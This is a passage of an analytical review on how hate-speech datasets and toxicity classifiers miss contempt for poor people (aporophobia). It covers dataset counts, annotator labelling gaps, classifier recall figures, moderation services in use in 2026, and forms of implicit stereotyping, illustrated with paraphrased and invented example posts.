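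The political objection is harder to answer. People disagree about how much welfare the state should pay, who should receive it and whether cities should allow tents in parks. Meta forbids calls to deny a protected group "economic entitlements". If it added poor people to its list of protected groups without changing its other rules, this clause could forbid a post that argues for cutting food stamps. Another clause, on denying access to spaces and social services, could forbid a post that asks a city to close a homeless camp.

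Meta already allows criticism of immigration policy, and TikTok allows users to discuss policies that affect protected groups if they do not make hateful attacks. Either company could write a similar exception for welfare and housing policy. Moderators would still have to distinguish criticism of policy from contempt for poor people, which can be difficult. For example, DRAX's annotators labelled a tweet demanding that someone clean up the homeless encampments as direct aporophobia, but its writer may only have wanted the city to clear the rubbish.

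Only the political objection gives a strong reason for caution, and it concerns how to word a rule more than whether to have one. Researchers who want to detect aporophobia can also avoid much of the dispute, because they can label contempt in a dataset without implying that anyone should delete it. Kiritchenko and colleagues write that platforms cannot simply ban such expressions from public view.

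### How much research considers class at all?

Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for terms such as "social class", "caste", "socio-economic" and "income". They found 78 papers and removed those that mentioned class only in passing, which left 20, although their table lists 21. They write in their abstract that only 20 papers "even mention" socioeconomic status, but it would be more accurate to say that only 20 did more than mention it in passing.

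Even that number overstates the attention to prejudice. Four of the papers concern language technology in low- and middle-income countries or regions, and three collected information about people's status but did not use it. The rest mostly studied how language varies with status, for example by predicting Twitter users' incomes from their tweets. One used restaurant prices as a stand-in for status. Such studies may help a classifier understand poor people's language, but they do not teach it to recognise contempt for them.

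The survey also missed some relevant work. Its search terms did not include "poor" or "poverty", and its table contains nothing published after 2022. It therefore leaves out the 2023 paper by Kiritchenko and colleagues, which appeared in the same archive. It also leaves out the 2022 study of word embeddings by Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues, published in a journal outside the archive.

There was almost no literature on prejudice against poor people, but it has grown since then. The DRAX paper lists four studies from 2024, on the association of poverty with crime, attitudes to homelessness, the stigma attached to poor people, and the relation between aporophobia and inequality. DRAX and *SESGO* followed in 2025, and *SocioEval* and *ACID* in 2026. A few researchers account for much of this work. Curto was an author of three of these eight works, including the study of inequality.

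Newer work has mostly bypassed the old definitions instead of changing them, so classifiers trained on older hate-speech datasets still rely on labels based on a list of groups that leaves out poor people.

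## How many examples do training datasets contain, and did annotators recognise them?

In the English datasets commonly used to train toxicity classifiers, annotators labelled very few attacks on poor people as toxic and more of them as harmless. Most of the evidence comes from Kiritchenko and colleagues, who searched nine datasets for mentions of the poor and relabelled some of the comments themselves.

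### A search of nine datasets

The researchers searched large, frequently used datasets about general toxicity for the same twelve terms as in their Twitter study: "the poor" (as a noun), "poor people", "poor families", "poor folks", "poor ppl", "homeless", "lower class", "low-income", "disadvantaged", "underprivileged", "welfare recipients" and "on welfare". They then counted how many of the matching texts had a label that amounted to toxic, such as "offensive", "hateful" or "abusive". In Civil Comments, a comment counted as toxic if more than half of its annotators had put it in the same category. The seven categories include insults, threats and attacks on identity.

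| Dataset | Where its makers found the texts | Texts | Mention the poor | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | All comments from about 50 news sites | 1,999,515 | 19,140 | 867 |
| Wiki Toxicity | Wikipedia discussion pages | 312,735 | 168 | 7 |
| Abusive and Hateful Tweets | Random tweets, plus negative ones containing an offensive word | 99,996 | 51 | 9 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Offensive joke forums, hate communities, older datasets | 44,875 | 68 | 60 |
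| Unhealthy Comments | Random short comments from a Canadian newspaper | 44,355 | 81 | 3 |
| Hate Speech and Offensive Tweets | Tweets containing terms from a list of hateful words | 24,783 | 16 | 13 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 16 Reddit forums likely to have above-average abuse | 23,417 | 84 | 17 |
| OLID | Tweets matching phrases such as "you are" and "MAGA" | 14,100 | 16 | 3 |
| HASOC-2019 | Twitter and Facebook posts found with offensive keywords and hashtags | 7,005 | 19 | 6 |

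Civil Comments supplies 19,140 of the 19,643 matches, and the other eight datasets supply the remaining 503. In Civil Comments, only 4.5% of the matching comments are labelled toxic, compared with 6% of all comments in its test set.

The figures for the Social Bias Inference Corpus are not comparable with the rest. Its annotators named the group each text targeted, and Kiritchenko and colleagues searched those descriptions, rather than the texts, for "poor", "poverty" and "homeless". A text therefore counted only if annotators had already identified poor people as its target, which helps to explain why 60 of the 68 texts are toxic. Most of the 68 are jokes from deliberately offensive forums.

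Annotators labelled 13 of the 16 relevant tweets in Hate Speech and Offensive Tweets as toxic, but this is also limited evidence that they recognised contempt for poor people. The dataset contains tweets collected using terms from Hatebase, an online list of hateful words, so annotators may have objected to one of those words and not to anything about poor people.

A toxic comment that mentions the poor may also attack someone else, such as a politician who cuts benefits. To see how often this happens, Kiritchenko and colleagues read the relevant comments in the Civil Comments test set, the part that developers hold back to check a trained classifier. It contains 194,641 comments:

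- 11,701 of them are toxic.
- 93 of the toxic comments mention the poor.
- 21 of those 93 express aporophobia, in the researchers' judgement.

Aporophobia therefore accounts for 1 in 557 of the toxic comments. If the proportions are the same in the rest of the dataset, two million comments include only about 200 examples from which a classifier could learn that contempt for the poor is toxic.

### Would slurs change the count?

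The search left out slurs, as the Twitter study had, so it could have missed the crudest abuse, but a separate audit suggests that it did not miss much. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) examined 15 widely cited English datasets, five of them in the table above. They searched the hateful texts for words associated with eleven kinds of target. Their list for class is almost entirely slurs, including "chav", "redneck", "trailer trash" and "dole bludger".

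Class accounted for about 1% of the hateful texts, compared with 22% for gender and 9% each for race and disability. The highest share for class was 5%, in Hate Speech and Offensive Tweets. Word matching is crude, and only 21 of the 33 matched texts that Yu and colleagues checked contained the predicted target. The list also fits classism better than aporophobia, because people use words such as "redneck" and "chav" to mock others' manners and background as much as their lack of money. But the two searches covered different vocabulary and both found very little.

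Both searches miss attacks that use none of the listed words. They also cover only English texts, so they cannot show whether datasets in other languages have the same gap.

### Why do the usual ways of collecting texts miss poor people?

Yu and colleagues also reviewed 341 papers, published up to March 2022, that introduced 492 datasets of hateful communication in many languages. Race was a stated target in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while class was rarely a stated target. The makers of 170 datasets explained how they collected their texts. About a third sampled at random, at least in part, and slightly fewer searched for keywords or topics.

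Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that dataset makers who use keywords tend to choose terms common in abuse about gender, ethnicity or religion. Other ways of finding abuse can also favour these subjects. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, for example, draws on two forums that Reddit banned for inciting violence against women, where a post calling homeless people lazy is unlikely to appear.

Researchers searching for abuse of the poor would also have struggled to find a suitable word list. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that most lexicons of social bias have no category for class, and that the few that do were not designed to identify aporophobia. Even when a keyword search finds posts that target poor people, a classifier trained on those posts may learn to react to the keywords themselves.

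Random sampling avoids these problems but finds too little abuse. Civil Comments includes every comment from its platform, and only about 1 in 9,300 comments in its test set was an attack on poor people that annotators recognised as toxic. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 9 million comments to collect 1,000 such examples.

The choice of website also affects how many comments mention the poor. Kiritchenko and colleagues attribute the large number of matches in Civil Comments to its size and lack of filtering, but its rate of matches is also unusually high, at about 96 in every 10,000 comments. The rate is 18 in Unhealthy Comments and 5 in Wiki Toxicity, although neither relied on a keyword search. Unhealthy Comments includes only comments of up to 250 characters, which have less room to mention anyone. Wikipedia's discussion pages are mostly about editing articles, so even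 a much larger random sample from them would contain little about poverty.

Adding class to the definition of hate speech would not be enough to fix this. Definitions usually omit class, though Yu and colleagues quote a paper on Indonesian tweets whose definition includes it. But in seven of their 15 English datasets, the makers named targets in the definition and did not try to label them in the data. Those targets were often scarce in the texts or missing.

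Attacks on the poor may also simply be rarer than attacks on other groups. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes the targets in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, as very skewed, and attributes this to the tendency of online hate to focus on characteristics such as race and gender. The low count in Civil Comments gives some support to this explanation, since nobody had filtered the comments by keyword, but that count includes only the attacks that annotators recognised.

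### Have newer datasets closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-dataset count on general-purpose datasets published since 2023. Several recent papers list the targets in such datasets, and poor people are still mostly absent from those lists.

HateBenchSet, published in 2025, contains 7,838 texts about 34 groups. According to *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), these groups fall into six categories: religion, origin, disability, gender, race and sexuality. None is economic. Language models wrote the texts, so the makers could have requested attacks on any group, and the difficulty of finding real examples does not explain the omission. Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to produce 791,000 texts, also about 34 groups. They chose the groups by following established benchmarks, so a group missing from the older lists can easily stay missing.

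*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) has a socio-economic category, but it contains only two groups, the working class and the elite. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz began with 265,959 posts from six older datasets, including Measuring Hate Speech, so they started with any gaps in those datasets. They then kept a post only if more than seven of eleven existing detectors flagged it, and they merged or dropped any group with fewer than 20 posts. If detectors tend to miss contempt for the poor, the first step removes most examples of it, and the second merges or drops the few that remain.

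Datasets from India show a similar pattern. *HateDay* (2024) lists the targets of five, using search keywords when the datasets' makers had not stated a target. Three cover caste, and together the five also cover religion, gender, ethnicity and politics, but none covers class or poverty.

### The comments that no annotator marked as toxic

Kiritchenko and colleagues next looked for aporophobia that the annotators had missed. They randomly sampled 300 comments from those in the Civil Comments test set that mentioned the poor and that no annotator had put in any of the seven toxic categories. They judged 54 of these (18%) to be aporophobic. Given the sample size, the true share by their standard is probably between 14% and 23%.

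They found the same problem in two other datasets. Among texts that mentioned the poor and were labelled harmless, they judged 6 of 65 (9%) aporophobic in the Contextual Abuse Dataset and 11 of 78 (14%) in Unhealthy Comments. These numbers are too small to show whether the annotators of either dataset recognised aporophobia better than those of Civil Comments.

The researchers identified 75 aporophobic comments in the Civil Comments test set, and 54 of them (72%) had a toxicity score of zero. The true proportion with harmless labels is probably higher, because the 21 toxic comments came from a search of the whole test set, while the 54 came from a sample of 300. The researchers also did not examine comments that only a minority of annotators found toxic.

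If annotators treated the training comments in the same way, more of the contempt for poor people in Civil Comments is labelled harmless than toxic, and classifiers trained on the dataset learn to give such comments low toxicity scores. The three classifiers that Kiritchenko and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the 54 comments.

If 18% of all 19,140 comments that mention the poor in Civil Comments are aporophobic, the dataset contains about 3,400 examples, more than six times as many as the 520 tweets labelled direct aporophobia in DRAX. This estimate is rough because the 18% was measured only on comments that nobody found toxic. But it suggests that Civil Comments, the largest dataset, lacks correct labels more than suitable texts, whereas the smaller datasets lack both.

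### Did the annotators share the prejudice?

Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude that aporophobic views can be very subtle and are so deeply rooted in society that none of the annotators considered the comments expressing them toxic. That is one possible explanation, but the annotators may also have been following their instructions, or the researchers may have counted too many comments as aporophobic.

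The instructions probably explain part of the result. The Civil Comments annotators were looking for incivility that would make people leave a discussion, and a politely worded claim that poor people are lazy may not do that. If so, they correctly answered the question they were given, which was not about prejudice. However, they could also have marked these 54 comments as insults or attacks on identity, and none of them did.

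The other two datasets suggest that different instructions would not have fully solved the problem. The annotators of Unhealthy Comments had to look for condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisations, which describe much of what people say about the poor, yet they missed 11 cases. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, two annotators read each post with the surrounding conversation and an expert-led group settled their disagreements, but they still missed 6 cases. Neither set of instructions is known to have mentioned poor people, so these results do not show what annotators would do if told to look for aporophobia.

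The researchers' definition covers implicit as well as explicit rejection, aversion or contempt, so labelling a comment takes a lot of judgement. A comment saying that people on welfare should be made to work could express contempt for the poor or an opinion about policy. The paper quotes none of the 54 comments, so readers cannot see how many are ambiguous in this way. It also does not report how many people labelled the sample or how often they agreed. The researchers were looking for aporophobia in comments they had selected because annotators had found nothing wrong, and this may have made the researchers more likely to see it.

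The 71% agreement on DRAX, which much of the same team built later, shows how much such judgements can vary. Curto and colleagues attributed most disagreements to short tweets with too little context, and added that aporophobia is hard to define precisely in borderline cases. Their task had three categories, so the figure does not apply directly to the 300 comments, but another team would probably not have found exactly 54 cases among them. But the main finding does not depend on the exact number, because if stricter readers rejected half of the 54, the remaining 27 would still outnumber the 21 that annotators had recognised.

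Psychology offers some indirect support for the idea that annotators share the stereotype. Merrell, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Resource possession in the mind's eye*, studied whether people who favour equality between social groups picture the poor differently from people who favour hierarchy. According to Petrova (2025), in *Egalitarians and anti-egalitarians share the same negative mental image of the poor*, the 625 British participants each saw 300 pairs of faces. Every face was the same photograph of a white man with random visual noise added, and participants chose the one in each pair that looked poor or, in some cases, rich. The researchers averaged the chosen images to produce a picture of what each group of participants had in mind.

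Egalitarians said kinder things about poor people than anti-egalitarians did, but the two groups' pictures were nearly identical. The researchers then showed the pictures to 394 new participants who did not know how they were made. These raters found the "poor" faces less warm, less competent and less healthy than the "rich" ones, whichever group the pictures came from. A third study, with 348 raters, found the same for traits such as laziness.

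This suggests that annotators who sincerely support equality may still have a negative image of poor people. It is weak evidence that the image affects their labels, because people can choose the face that looks poor if they know the stereotype, even if they don't believe it. Labelling comments is also more like rating the faces than producing them, and politics did affect the ratings, with egalitarian raters seeing less difference between the poor and rich faces. The study did not measure how participants behaved towards poor people, and faces are very different from comments on a news site.

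The stereotype of poor people may also be partly positive. In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, participants rated poor people as less competent than rich people (4.0 against 4.7, where 4 is about the middle of the scale) but warmer (4.8 against 3.9). Annotators with this mixed view might accept a comment that calls poor people incapable but object to one that calls them cruel.

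To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same 300 comments to new annotators, some with the original instructions and some with instructions that name poor people as a possible target. If the second group flagged most of the 54 comments and the first did not, the original instructions were the main problem. If neither group flagged them, the cause would be a shared stereotype or an overly broad definition. Labels from people who have been poor could help to decide which.

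## How often do existing classifiers miss it?

In the two published tests, general toxicity classifiers missed most contempt for poor people. They flagged at most 4 of 54 aporophobic news comments that annotators had judged harmless, and only about a fifth to a quarter of the directly aporophobic tweets in DRAX. Largely the same team ran both tests, using older research models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the moderation systems widely used in 2026.

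### News comments

Kiritchenko and colleagues ran three public classifiers, all built on RoBERTa, on the 75 aporophobic comments they had identified in the Civil Comments test set. The classifiers were Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments; a model the paper calls Wiki+Civil, trained on Civil Comments and Wiki Toxicity; and TweetEval, trained on OLID, a collection of tweets. A comment counted as flagged if it scored above 0.5.

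The paper gives the results as recall, which converts into these counts:

| Classifier | Flagged, of 21 that annotators had labelled toxic | 95% range | Flagged, of 54 that annotators had passed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 12 (57%) | 37–76% | 0 | 0–7% |
| Wiki+Civil | 14 (67%) | 45–83% | 1 (2%) | 0–10% |
| TweetEval | 18 (86%) | 65–95% | 4 (7%) | 3–18% |

The ranges are Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples, and they show the plausible values for recall on similar comments. With only 21 comments, each one changes recall by almost 5 points, so Detoxify might catch anywhere from just over a third to three quarters of such comments. But the difference in recall between the 21 comments and the 54 is far too large to be chance.

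The classifiers flagged 12 (16%), 15 (20%) and 22 (29%) of all 75 comments. On the full test set, they caught between 83% and 86% of the toxic comments. Even the lower percentages probably overstate how many aporophobic comments they catch, because the 54 are only a sample of the aporophobic comments that annotators had not marked as toxic.

### What the near-zero scores measure

The result on the 54 comments is close to circular for Detoxify and Wiki+Civil. Their developers trained them to predict the labels that Civil Comments annotators would give, and the researchers chose these 54 because no annotator had objected to them. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would flag none of them. Detoxify's failure to flag any therefore mostly reflects the annotators' labels, and adds little to the finding that the annotators missed these comments.

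The usual way of evaluating classifiers makes them look slightly better if they miss the 54. When developers calculate precision on the full test set, flagging any of the 54 counts as a false alarm. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Many studies tested Perspective against labels made under the same annotation scheme as its training data. A classifier that follows the scheme will do well on such a test even if the scheme fails to capture toxicity.

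TweetEval is outside this circle because it learned from a different set of labels. But its 4 flags are weak evidence that it recognised anything, because it flags so many comments of every kind. Its precision on the full test set was only 0.31, compared with 0.57 for Detoxify and 0.58 for Wiki+Civil. The number of false alarms follows from the published figures:

- The test set contains 11,701 toxic comments, and TweetEval caught 85% of them, or about 9,900.
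- At a precision of 0.31, it must have flagged about 32,000 comments in total.
- About 22,000 of those were among the 183,000 comments labelled non-toxic, a false-alarm rate of 12%.

TweetEval flagged 7% of the 54 aporophobic comments, so there is no sign that contempt for the poor raised its scores. The comparison is rough, because the 183,000 comments include some that a minority of annotators found toxic, and classifiers probably flag those more often. The same calculation gives Detoxify and Wiki+Civil false-alarm rates of about 4%, so each would have flagged about two of the 54 by accident.

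The 21 comments that annotators had labelled toxic are better evidence of a fault in the models, because the annotators and the researchers agreed on them. Detoxify caught 57% of them, compared with 83% of all toxic comments, and Wiki+Civil caught 67%, compared with 86%. If the models were as good at catching aporophobic comments as other toxic ones, Detoxify would do this badly on 21 comments only about once in 200 tries, and Wiki+Civil about once in 50.

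This shortfall would make sense if the models' training data contained very few such examples. Or the 21 comments may have been milder than most toxic comments, and so harder for any classifier to detect. TweetEval had no shortfall, but it flagged nearly twice as many comments overall as either of the other classifiers.

### Tweets from DRAX

Curto and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf classifiers, ToxDect and RoBERTa Toxicity Classifier, on DRAX. The second appears to be Wiki+Civil under a newer address. If so, the two tests cover four models in total. Since both classifiers only label text "toxic" or "non-toxic", the researchers counted direct aporophobia as toxic and everything else, including tweets reporting aporophobia, as non-toxic. They tested on 586 tweets from the last month of the collection, 173 of which were direct aporophobia. For comparison, they trained a RoBERTa model on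 the earlier DRAX tweets.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 (weighted average of both classes) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxDect | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa Toxicity Classifier | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa trained on DRAX | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Always answering "non-toxic" | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, is a baseline that labels every tweet "non-toxic." It would get 413 of the 586 tweets right (70.5%), more than either off-the-shelf classifier got right.

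Their F1 scores are slightly better than the program's because of how the paper calculates F1. It works out a separate F1 for each class and averages the two, weighted by the number of tweets in each. For the program that always answers "non-toxic":

- On the non-toxic class, precision is 413 ÷ 586 = 0.705 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × 0.705 × 1 ÷ 1.705 = 0.827.
- On the toxic class, it catches nothing, so F1 = 0.
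- The weighted average is (413 × 0.827 + 173 × 0) ÷ 586 = 0.58.

An F1 of 0.60 therefore sounds respectable but is only 0.02 above the score of a program that never reads the tweets.

The paper does not report the off-the-shelf classifiers' recall on direct aporophobia, but the averages it does report allow a close estimate. Judging by their scores, ToxDect flagged about 35 of the 173 directly aporophobic tweets (20%) and about 79 of the other 413 (19%), so it was hardly more likely to flag a tweet that expressed contempt for poor people than one that did not. RoBERTa Toxicity Classifier flagged about 40 (23%) and 60 (15%) respectively. Allowing for rounding, ToxDect could have flagged 31 to 38 of the directly aporophobic tweets, and RoBERTa Toxicity Classifier 35 to 47.

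Some of these errors occur because detecting aporophobia and detecting toxicity are different tasks. The DRAX annotators labelled a tweet saying that the scariest thing in the world is to be homeless as direct aporophobia, because it expresses fear. A toxicity classifier that labels it non-toxic is right by most definitions of toxicity. A tweet saying that Tories just hate the poor counts as non-toxic in this test because it reports other people's contempt, but a classifier could reasonably flag it as an attack on Tories.

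The comparison with the trained model is also uneven, because that model had learned from tweets that the same team had found with the same search terms and labelled under the same guidelines. Classifiers often do much worse on an unfamiliar collection, even when it covers familiar targets. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, had an F1 of 85.3% on HateBenchSet but 55.5% on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *HateBench* (2025) reports that a version of Detoxify trained only on Wikipedia comments also did much worse on other datasets.

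So we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.80 to the classifiers' difficulty with contempt for poor people. To measure how much of the gap that difficulty explains, researchers could collect and label tweets about another group, such as immigrants, in the same way and run the same classifiers on both sets. They could also test lower thresholds, for which neither paper reports results.

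### Does training on other targets carry over?

A model trained on plenty of abuse of women, immigrants and religious minorities may still not recognise abuse of the poor. The main evidence is an experiment in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers combined four datasets, including Civil Comments, and sorted the hateful texts by target. They trained a separate classifier for each of the ten groups with enough examples, including women, Black people, Jews and Christians, and tested it on texts about all ten. F1 was often above 70% when the training and test texts concerned the same group, and often below 40% when they did not.

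The type of group made a large difference, and mattered more than whether the group was socially dominant or marginalised. Models transferred better between groups defined in similar ways, such as two ethnic groups, than from an ethnic group to one defined by gender. They transferred poorly between race and religion, but even worse from either to gender and sexuality, perhaps because people who attack Muslims often attack Arabs at the same time.

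Yoder and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because many of the words most typical of hate against a group come from stereotypes about that group or from its history. If so, a classifier trained on racist posts will probably miss a complaint about encampments or handouts. It might do better with insults that people also use against other groups, such as calling the poor criminals. The experiment could not test either prediction, because it had enough examples only of hate based on race or ethnicity, religion, and gender or sexuality.

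The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary classifiers. Each model was trained on hateful texts about one group and harmless texts that were either about that group or had no labelled target. A model could therefore score fairly well by treating the group's name as a sign of hate, but that shortcut fails on texts about other groups. Detoxify and similar models learn from abuse of many groups, which makes the shortcut less useful.

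More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that for groups that classifiers detected poorly, training on all 34 groups in their synthetic dataset worked better than training on the poorly detected group alone. This suggests that examples about other targets can help, at least when the training data also include the group in question, but training data usually include almost nothing about poor people.

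Newer models still detect hate against some groups better than others. Llama Guard 3's F1 on HateBenchSet was 89.6% for religion but 78.3% for sexuality, and for individual groups it ranged from 92.8% for Christians to 63.5% for straight people. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open language models on ten target groups and found average detection scores from 0.57 for hate against women to 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people. It describes these results as consistent with the 2022 experiment. But differences between groups are only indirect evidence about transfer, since some groups may attract subtler abuse than others.

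### Which systems are in use in 2026?

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active only until 31 December and that the company will not help users migrate directly to another tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times*.

Perspective's users can choose from several replacements. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A website that switches from Perspective to Detoxify may be adopting one of the models that missed nearly all the contempt in the news comments.

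According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the current model behind its free moderation service is based on GPT-4o and is more accurate than the previous one. OpenAI's guide for developers defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. It classes hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. An attack on poor people could therefore still be flagged, but as harassment.

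OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate, but it does not break these scores down by target, so they do not show how well the model handles attacks on the poor. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The test data included TweetEval and a sample of Jigsaw's toxic comments, and general collections of this kind contain few attacks on the poor.

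Operators of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can write their moderation policy into the prompt, so a website could add poor people to its list of protected groups in one sentence, without retraining the model. Some operators are turning to general language models instead. Users on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, have recommended these models as a substitute for Perspective.

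No published study appears to have measured how well any of these products detects contempt for poor people. The closest is an experiment by Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built sentences from templates such as "All [group] are criminals" and "Some [group] are a drain on the system", and inserted the names of 125 groups, including "poor people", "beggars" and "hobos". Most sentences had a second phrase, ranging from a vague call for action to a demand for extermination. Seven systems then scored each sentence for hate from 0 to 1. The systems included Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and general models such as GPT-4o.

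| Type of group | Average hate score |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 |
| Race | 0.786 |
| Religion | 0.737 |
| Immigration status | 0.686 |
| Class | 0.576 |
| Ideology | 0.557 |
| Special interests, such as animal rights | 0.500 |

The systems scored the same abuse much lower when it targeted a class than when it targeted a race. This suggests that newer systems also treat poor people as a less protected group, but the averages don't reliably show how large the difference is, because the ten class groups include rich people as well as poor ones, and most of the names in the sexual-orientation and race categories are slurs, which raise the score by themselves. Fasching and Lelkes also asked the general models to rate hate speech, and a low score for abuse of the poor is correct if hate speech means attacks on protected groups. Each group appeared in 7,668 hateful sentences, so an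 average for "poor people" would be easy to calculate, but the paper's text does not give one.

Two other studies address the question indirectly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. A service that has not learned to associate "homeless" with hate may therefore miss abuse that it would catch if the target were Black people. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) tested six general language models, none of them a moderation product, on texts about homelessness. The best had an average F1 of about 44% across 16 categories.

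Researchers could run DRAX through most of these systems in an afternoon. They have until 31 December to test Perspective, after which they will have to rely on stored scores, such as those Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

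## Why does subtle stereotyping escape detection?

Classifiers learn mostly from words that often appear in abuse, but a writer can stereotype poor people without using those words. Researchers call such language implicit abuse because it contains no slur, threat or profanity, and the reader has to infer the insult. Large language models understand more of what people leave unsaid, but in published tests they still miss much implicit abuse or flag too many harmless posts.

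### What a classifier learns from words

The simplest toxicity classifier gives every word a weight. To score a text, it adds the weights of the words to a fixed starting value and converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, each toxic example raises the weight of every word in it in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each harmless example lowers the weight of every word in it in proportion to *p*. A slur that appears almost only in toxic texts therefore gains a large positive weight, while "the", which appears everywhere, gains almost none. A word's weight stops changing when the increases and decreases cancel out, which happens when the average score of the training texts containing the word equals the share of them that annotators called toxic.

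In Civil Comments, comments that mention the poor are labeled toxic slightly less often than comments in general. A model of this kind that treated every mention of the poor as the same word would therefore predict a slightly lower chance of toxicity when that word appeared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −3, a slur has a weight of 4, and "disgusting" has a weight of 1.5. A post containing both words has a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. A post with only neutral words stays at −3 and scores 0.05, whatever it implies.

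RoBERTa and similar models interpret each word in its context, so they can distinguish "they are animals" from "they love animals". But they learn from the same labels as simpler models. If vocabulary alone predicts most of those labels correctly, training does little to improve how they handle the rest.

Vocabulary still strongly affects how classifiers score ordinary tweets. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on a single day in September 2022, then ran the best specialised classifier they could find for each of eight languages. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but did not attack a protected group.

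### Forms of implicit abuse

A writer can presuppose an insult instead of asserting it. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) quotes a news story in which a correspondent suggests shifting attention from "poor parents who repeatedly make bad decisions" to their children. The correspondent takes the bad decisions for granted, so a reader can reject the suggestion and still absorb the insult. The phrase is also ambiguous, since it could refer only to those poor parents who do make bad decisions.

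A post can also attack poor people without naming them. "Food stamps just buy cigarettes and junk food" (an invented example) mentions no group, but anyone who knows who receives food stamps can tell it is aimed at poor people. Kiritchenko and colleagues list hunger, benefits and ghettos among the subjects that can evoke poor people. "Ghetto" is especially difficult because it can evoke race as well as poverty.

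Some stereotypes are worded as factual claims or policy proposals. Curto and colleagues illustrate the mildest kind of aporophobia with "Poor people tend to abuse alcohol", which could pass for a research finding. The proposal "Nobody should get benefits without a drug test" (also invented) hints that claimants take drugs, but a person could support the test without despising anyone.

Pity is the hardest form to recognise as disrespect because it uses kind words. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, give the example of a businessman who asks better-off families, "why not adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty?" He means well, but he presents poor families as dependants waiting for a rescuer and charity as a simple cure for poverty.

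### A tweet about drugs and alcohol

One tweet in DRAX, which the researchers paraphrased to protect its writer, reads: "Leave the drugs and alcohol out and you won't be homeless, will you?" The annotators labelled it direct aporophobia. To reach the same conclusion, a reader has to take several steps:

1. The tweet looks like an instruction but works as a conditional: if you avoid drugs and alcohol, you will not be homeless.
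2. If avoiding them guarantees a home, then anyone without a home must have failed to avoid them. Taken literally, the tweet implies that every homeless person drinks or takes drugs.
3. "Leave out" suggests that people can stop whenever they like, which makes homelessness their own fault.
4. "Will you?" invites agreement, as if the claim were obvious.
5. The claim is false, because people also become poor through illness, divorce or low wages. A reader who does not know this may take the tweet for sound advice.

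A classifier that adds up word weights takes none of these steps. Suppose "drugs" has a weight of 0.3, "alcohol" 0.2 and "homeless" 0.1, and the other words have none. The total is −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, and the score is 0.08. The conditional does not affect the score, because the sum ignores word order. A model such as RoBERTa accounts for word order and could learn what this construction implies, but it would need many labelled examples, and the usual training datasets contain very few attacks of any kind on poor people.

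Another DRAX tweet, "Take heroin and you'll find yourself ruined, homeless, fallen in the gutters", shows why the logic matters. It has the same construction and also connects drugs with homelessness, but the annotators labelled it neither direct nor reporting aporophobia. A warning that heroin leads to homelessness leaves open why most homeless people lost their homes. Because the warning uses harsher words than the accusation, a classifier that relies on vocabulary would probably give it a higher score. The best model trained on DRAX did mistake it for direct aporophobia.

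The label on the drugs and alcohol tweet can be disputed. If its writer was replying to someone who had just described his own addiction, "you" may mean only that person, which would make the tweet blunt advice rather than a stereotype. Neither an annotator nor a model can settle this without seeing the conversation.

### Denied stereotypes

A person who writes that "not all homeless people are drug addicts" is defending homeless people but also repeating the association between homelessness and addiction. Kiritchenko and colleagues explain this by citing Camiel Beukeboom and Christian Burgers's 2019 review of how people share stereotypes through language. The sentence rejects only the word "all", so a reader may still conclude that many or even most homeless people are addicts. It also offers no other description to replace the stereotype, as a sentence saying that some homeless people have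 jobs would.

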